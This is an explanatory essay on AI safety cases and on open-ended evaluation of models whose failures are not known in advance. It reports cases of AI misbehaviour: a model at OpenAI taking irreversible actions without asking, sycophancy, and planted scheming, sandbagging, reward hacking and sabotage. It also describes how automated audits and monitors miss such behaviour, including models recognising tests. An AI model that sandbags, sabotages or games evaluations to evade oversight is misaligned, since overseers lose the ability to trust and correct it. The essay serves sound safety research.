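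Coral reaches much the same conclusion in MIRI's sequel. She says that if nothing important breaks when a program fails, it is probably better to fix bugs as they appear.

### When nobody can meet the demand

A high-assurance safety case shows that the chance of catastrophe is very small. Some people who work on AI safety doubt that companies can produce one in time for the systems that would need it most. One estimate is that companies have less than a 20 percent chance of making such a case if AIs that outperform top human experts at practically all intellectual work arrive within four years. The case would have to show that the total risk of existential catastrophe from everything a company does is below 0.25 percent.

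The company would have to show that it could protect its models from theft by the most capable governments, which is widely thought to be very hard. It would also have to rule out scheming. According to the argument, even uniformly favourable evidence might leave about a 3 percent probability of scheming. To reach 0.25 percent, the company would need to reduce the risk a further twelvefold, for instance by restricting and monitoring the AI so closely that it couldn't do much damage if it were scheming. On the same argument, there is about a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold reduction of this sort would be infeasible at a tolerable cost. Earlier AIs could speed up the work, but the company would first need to know that they weren't sabotaging it.

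These figures are personal judgements, and a developer could reasonably ask what they are based on. The difficulty they describe is more convincing than the exact numbers, because a scheming model would try to pass tests for scheming.

Failing to produce a safety case doesn't show that a system is dangerous. The system may be 80 percent likely to be safe even though nobody can tell whether it is. But if an error would be so harmful that the risk must be below 0.25 percent, an 80 percent chance of safety is far too low, and the company should wait.

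According to the argument, companies won't wait. MIRI's Coral estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least two more years or 50 percent more time, whichever is less, and a rival can always go faster by being careless. A company that paused for long could lose its place among the leaders. Part of the argument is that even a relatively careful company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from other companies' models.

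This amounts to claiming that B, the cost of holding back, is larger than it looks. It may be, but the acceptable risk depends heavily on B. If the company advising hospitals raised its estimate of B from £1 million to £50 million, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.5 percent to about 20 percent. Companies profit from a high estimate, so somebody else should check it.

A company that goes ahead without a high-assurance case could still publish its risk estimate and its reasons for accepting the risk. A statement like "We think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and waiting would be worse" is alarming, but outsiders can dispute both the estimate and the judgment about waiting. They can't do much with an unsupported claim that the system is safe. The company could also reduce H by limiting what the system is allowed to do, which would leave it with an easier claim to defend. Tests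 that could produce clear evidence of danger become more valuable too, since the results might persuade a company to stop when a missing safety case would not.

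## How should AI evaluations be run when the failures are not known in advance?

Evaluators who can't say how a model might fail can still decide beforehand what would count as failure, how they will search for it, and what would make them withdraw their verdict. Much of the evidence about which search methods work comes from experiments where researchers plant a problem in a model and see whether others can find it.

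### Before testing

Evaluators should first write down the model's intended use and the failure criterion. Suppose a hospital wants a model that advises pharmacists on drug doses. The criterion "No patient comes to serious harm because of the model's advice" covers harm from a missed allergy and from causes nobody has thought of, while "The model doesn't confuse milligrams with micrograms" covers only one failure mode.

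Evaluators can also use a description of unwanted behaviour to search for failures. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called SURF that takes such a description, for instance "contradicts a user who is right", and searches for ordinary prompts that cause the behaviour. It builds prompts by combining features such as subject and phrasing, and a second model scores the answers. Features that led to bad answers then appear more often in the next round. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a worried message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. SURF can find such failures without anyone guessing which prompts cause them, but only if someone has described the kind of failure to look for.

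The people who design the tests also need to know the criterion. In 2026 an OpenAI model working on long tasks inside the company took actions it should not have taken. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* examines this in terms of verification and validation, the engineering discipline of checking systems against their requirements. It notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already required models to ask the user before some actions, including irreversible ones. The existing tests missed the problem, and OpenAI did not mention the Model Spec in its public account of the incidents. OpenAI has published a set of tests for the Model Spec, so it wasn't ignoring the document. But investigators who don't ask which requirement a failure violated are unlikely to find out why the tests for that requirement missed it.

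### Searching for a planted secret

A fixed list of tests is worth running, because old failures come back and a list lets people compare one model with the next. Open-ended evaluation adds a search for harmful behaviour that the list doesn't cover. Researchers measure how good such a search is with auditing games, in which one team secretly gives a model a flaw and others try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and then to conceal it. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

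Access to more than the model's answers seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the company later gave the same challenge to an AI agent. A tool for searching the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, were key to winning. An outside evaluator who can only talk to a model doesn't have either kind of tool.

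In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to find models that were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They made the game harder by including models that were not sandbagging. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

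Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. Evaluators could still use it to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were affected. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than the kind they had planted.

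### What automated auditors find and miss

A general-purpose model can behave in far more ways than people can test by hand, as Anthropic noted when it released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a short description of a scenario. One model, the auditor, then plays out the scenario with the model under test, and another model judges the transcript.

One of Anthropic's earlier agents won the hidden-objective game 13 percent of the time, partly because it kept pursuing its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42 percent. Another early agent, designed for broad searches, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

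In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, with an average rate across tools of 51.3 percent for the easiest group and 22.2 percent for the hardest. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because it was told that every model had a hidden behavior and was not penalized for wrong guesses.

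Showing auditors the results of standard tests can narrow their open-ended search. Some of the agents received summaries of what Petri had found using its standard scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for sabotage. Their overall success rate was 30.9 percent, slightly worse than without the summaries. They became better at spotting models that agree with users who are wrong, finding this in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri. Evaluators could reduce this effect by letting some auditors search before they see the standard test results.

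Averages can also hide what an audit has found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without teaching them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models and ran Anthropic's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who worked from the results identified all five models correctly within two hours, but the automated reports and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

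The evidence against the other two was in the transcripts, and the tool had usually flagged it, but it did not show up in the summary. Suppose 5 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.02, which looks unremarkable. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and evaluators looking for failures they can't name should do the same.

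Another difficulty is that models can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that more realistic scenarios roughly halved how often Claude models said that they were being tested. However, the changes also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so inconspicuous that models missed them. A clean result may then mean only that the model didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. This raised the audits' realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but didn't significantly change how often models cheated.

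Failure rates from automated audits are hard to apply to real use. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs, often through overeagerness. The 17 scenarios were designed to give the models a reason for sabotage, so the figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary user will encounter such misbehaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that audits can also make a model look safer than it is, because existing auditor models may refuse to play a malicious user or play one badly.

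Newer methods are designed so that auditors don't have to guess what to ask. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, which can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled experiments, but nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

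### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Evaluators who built a safety case are badly placed to see its flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that developers could have a different team build a countercase, which is an argument, with evidence, that the system is unsafe. The second team would begin by arguing for the doubts that the first team says it has dealt with and against the first team's claims.

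The hospital might argue in its case that a wrong dose can't reach a patient because a pharmacist checks every recommendation. The opposing team would look for evidence that pharmacists check less carefully after months of good advice. That evidence alone could defeat the case, since a countercase needs only one strong objection. One reason to begin from the existing case is that a team starting afresh might waste time objecting to arguments nobody had made. Bloomfield and Rushby hadn't yet tested how useful countercases are. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did similar work.

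Somebody then has to keep track of the doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form with one card for each doubt. Drawing on 46 papers, they arranged the form around six questions:

- What part of the safety case does the doubt affect?
- Why does it matter, and what does it assume?
- Who raised or reviewed it, and with what expertise?
- When does it arise?
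- Where in the system, and in which conditions?
- How will people deal with it, and what risk will remain?

The main example concerns a drone that must avoid other aircraft when its operator can't see it. The safety case assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. In 15 of 100 test missions, disagreement between sensors made the drone alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it, mostly in mixed visibility such as glare near the horizon. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can see from the card that this doesn't address radar clutter, another cause listed there, and that some airframes can't use the remedy. The card marks the doubt as open.

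Gohar and colleagues noticed that several doubts in published safety cases amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which is no more helpful than "spurious echoes" at Thule. The form pushes people to say how something might fail, but it can't make them think of a doubt. Its designers have tried it in only two detailed case studies.

### When to stop searching

A search for unknown failures has no natural end, so evaluators need some other reason to stop. Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, reviewed research on the chemical industry and found a significant gap between the accidents companies plan for and the major accidents that happen. They concluded that identifying hazards is never finished.

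An obvious reason to stop testing is that the search no longer finds anything, but this shows only that one approach has been exhausted. SURF stops when its scores level off, usually after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel because each one settles on a different kind of prompt. Good–Turing estimation has the same limitation, since it predicts what more of the same search would find.

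Planted problems give a better idea of how many real problems an audit missed. Suppose an audit finds 7 of 10 planted problems, along with 14 real ones. If the real problems were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 20 in total and 6 remain. If they were as hard to find as the behaviours in AuditBench's most difficult group, there were about 63 and 49 remain. Evaluators rarely know which estimate is closer, so they should plant several kinds of problems, including some that are hard to find.

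*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post by someone who has taken part in audits of computer systems, argues that an audit that finds only easy problems should make people worry about the hard ones. Its author also expects auditors to retest after a repair, using the version the company means to release. A repair can fail or cause a new problem, and the original audit could not have detected either.

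When to stop searching depends on the stakes. Another month has little point if it couldn't plausibly change the decision to release a recipe service, but it could easily be worthwhile for a hospital. Evaluators should set the stopping rule before they start, or they will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. A hospital might require two teams with different methods to each search for 40 hours, find at least 8 of 10 planted problems, and find nothing else serious. If a team finds only 5 of the planted problems, the hospital can improve the search or make a weaker claim.

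### Releasing in stages

A gradual release lets unlisted failures appear while few people are exposed to them. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 10,000 conversations. In a first stage of 30,000 conversations, it has a 95 percent chance of happening at least once. Releasing the model straight away to people who hold 10 million conversations would produce about 1,000 such failures.

The first stage of a staged release helps only if someone notices the failure before the next stage begins. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the police, so a two-week trial would have ended long before the discovery. The early users must also resemble the later ones. Their approval isn't enough, since users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

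Companies can treat use by their own staff as the first stage. After the incidents on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new safeguards. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the disclosure but did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer, because models will get better at evading it. Replaying old incidents also shows little about how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

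Incident reports help other developers extend their own lists of failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out a voluntary framework for how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. It came with six reports covering the previous six months. A company that reports more incidents than its rivals may be looking harder for them, so customers and regulators who punish high counts will discourage companies from looking.

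### Watching the assumptions

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in a safety case, with a limit set in advance. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody knows what might go wrong. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 gave little weight to people who wanted deeply personal advice. Regularly counting requests for such advice might have shown that the tests no longer matched how people used the model, even if nobody had anticipated sycophancy.

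The hospital could occasionally insert a wrong dose into the recommendations, with a safeguard to stop it reaching a patient, and record how many the pharmacists catch. If they began to catch fewer, that would be a sign that they had come to trust the model too much. Counting harmed patients would reveal the same problem, but only after the harm had happened.

Predictions can serve as indicators too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes the openings of recent real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Auditors look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and estimate how often each known kind will occur. After release, the company makes the same measurements on real conversations. If the predictions are badly wrong, something about the model or its users differs from what the evaluators assumed. Conversations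 from before the release can't represent a use that people take up only afterwards, but the second set of measurements might reveal it.

Indicators can also mislead people. Lindhout and colleagues warn that companies with poor indicators tend to overestimate their own safety. For example, a hospital that tracked only how quickly the model answered would see excellent results but learn nothing about doses.

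When an indicator crosses its limit, somebody should reopen the safety case. A new version of the model, a new group of users, or a serious incident might also trigger a review. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing systems that automatically update safety cases need people to specify the triggers beforehand, and cope badly with changes in context. Two simple additions help. An expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change, and a general trigger covers any serious problem that doesn't match a recorded doubt. Such a problem is evidence that the original search was poor, so reviewers should repeat some of the search as well as adding the problem to the list.

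### Safeguards that fail together

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of the failure. A limit on the dose a pump can deliver protects the patient from a software fault, a typing error or an attacker. Several such safeguards should protect people better than one, provided they don't all fail at once.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a system with ten safeguards, each of which fails 10 percent of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single safeguard.

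Even a small overlap in the situations where safeguards fail greatly raises the chance of harm. If one situation in 100 defeats all ten safeguards, the chance of harm is at least 1 percent, however independent they are the rest of the time. That is 100 million times the one-in-10-billion chance if they always failed independently. When nobody knows what the failures will be, testing each safeguard separately cannot rule out such a situation.

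Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several methods at once, although the methods do differ. They say researchers should often favour a method whose failures are less correlated with the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose a hospital already has a safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, cuts the risk to 5 percent. Adding instead a safeguard that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the first, cuts the risk to 3 percent.

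Evaluators with different blind spots are less likely to all miss the same failure. In its tests for Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three, which should help if one company's models share a blind spot, but not if all the models share it. A human who reads the transcripts, or a rule that the model being tested can't reach the internet, is more likely to fail for different reasons than the auditors and judges.

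### Rewriting "the model is safe"

The hospital can now replace "the model is safe" with something that people can check. The details below are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| Use | Version 3 of the model advises pharmacists on drug doses for adult inpatients. A pharmacist approves every dose. |
| Failure criterion | A recommendation fails if following it would cause death or lasting injury, for any reason. |
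| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 recommendations fail. |
| Search done | A separate team spent 80 hours arguing that version 2 was unsafe and found four problems, which the developer fixed. Two pharmacists then checked version 3's advice on 30,000 past cases and found no failures. They caught 18 of 20 dangerous recommendations planted among the cases. |
| Doubts left | The pharmacists may overlook harm that takes months to appear. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The separate team found only 7 of 10 planted problems, so it probably missed some real ones. |
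| Expiry | Six months after release, or when the model changes, whichever comes first. |
| Events that withdraw it | The model's advice contributes to a death or lasting injury. Pharmacists catch fewer than 8 in 10 planted errors in any month. More than 2 percent of requests concern children. A serious problem appears that matches none of the doubts above. |

The figure of 1 in 5,000 leaves some room for error. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean cases give an upper 95 percent limit of 1 in 10,000 if the pharmacists recognise every failure. If they recognise 90 percent, as the planted errors suggest, the limit is 1 in 9,000. The claim would hold even if they recognised only half. The claim also depends on future patients resembling past ones, which is why the hospital also watches for requests about children.

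A pharmacist also approves each dose, which gives patients protection that isn't counted in the figure. If pharmacists on the wards catch 8 in 10 dangerous recommendations, fewer than 1 in 25,000 recommendations would be dangerous and get past them. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, so the hospital shouldn't rely too heavily on this second figure.

A reader of this version knows what the hospital is relying on and can object to a particular part of it. A paediatrician can see that nobody has tested the model for her patients. A critic can argue that 80 hours was too short without naming a fault in the model.

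### The cost, and the risk of paperwork

All of this takes a lot of work. If each pharmacist spends one minute on each case, checking the 30,000 cases takes 1,000 hours. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 hours on five models and still misjudged most of them. Repeating the checks may take the most work, since the claim lapses whenever the model changes and developers change their models often. The hospital could reduce this work by automating part of the replay and having pharmacists check only the answers that differ from the previous version's, but it would then need evidence that unchanged answers are still right. For a recipe service, a short criterion, a brief search and a way for users to complain might be enough.

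The more serious objection is that such claims will become a formality. The people who wrote the Nimrod's many safety-case documents already believed that the aircraft was safe. Gohar and colleagues expect some of their own users to practise "defeater hacking", which means recording trivial doubts and omitting important ones to make the case look strong. They suggest that automated searches of failure records and assessment by outsiders could help. Independent control of the tests may help too. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will regard Petri's results as neutral.

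A form can also distract people from the work it describes. Engineers who have to complete 40 cards by Friday will probably write short ones, and they might have learned more by spending an afternoon reading the transcripts. Evaluators should drop any field that has never affected a decision.

It is fairly easy to test whether a safety claim would be withdrawn when the conditions for withdrawing it are met. An outside assessor could arrange a drill with the hospital's management and, without warning the staff, report an invented incident that meets one of the conditions. If the model is still advising pharmacists a week later and nobody has reopened the safety case, the conditions are not being enforced.
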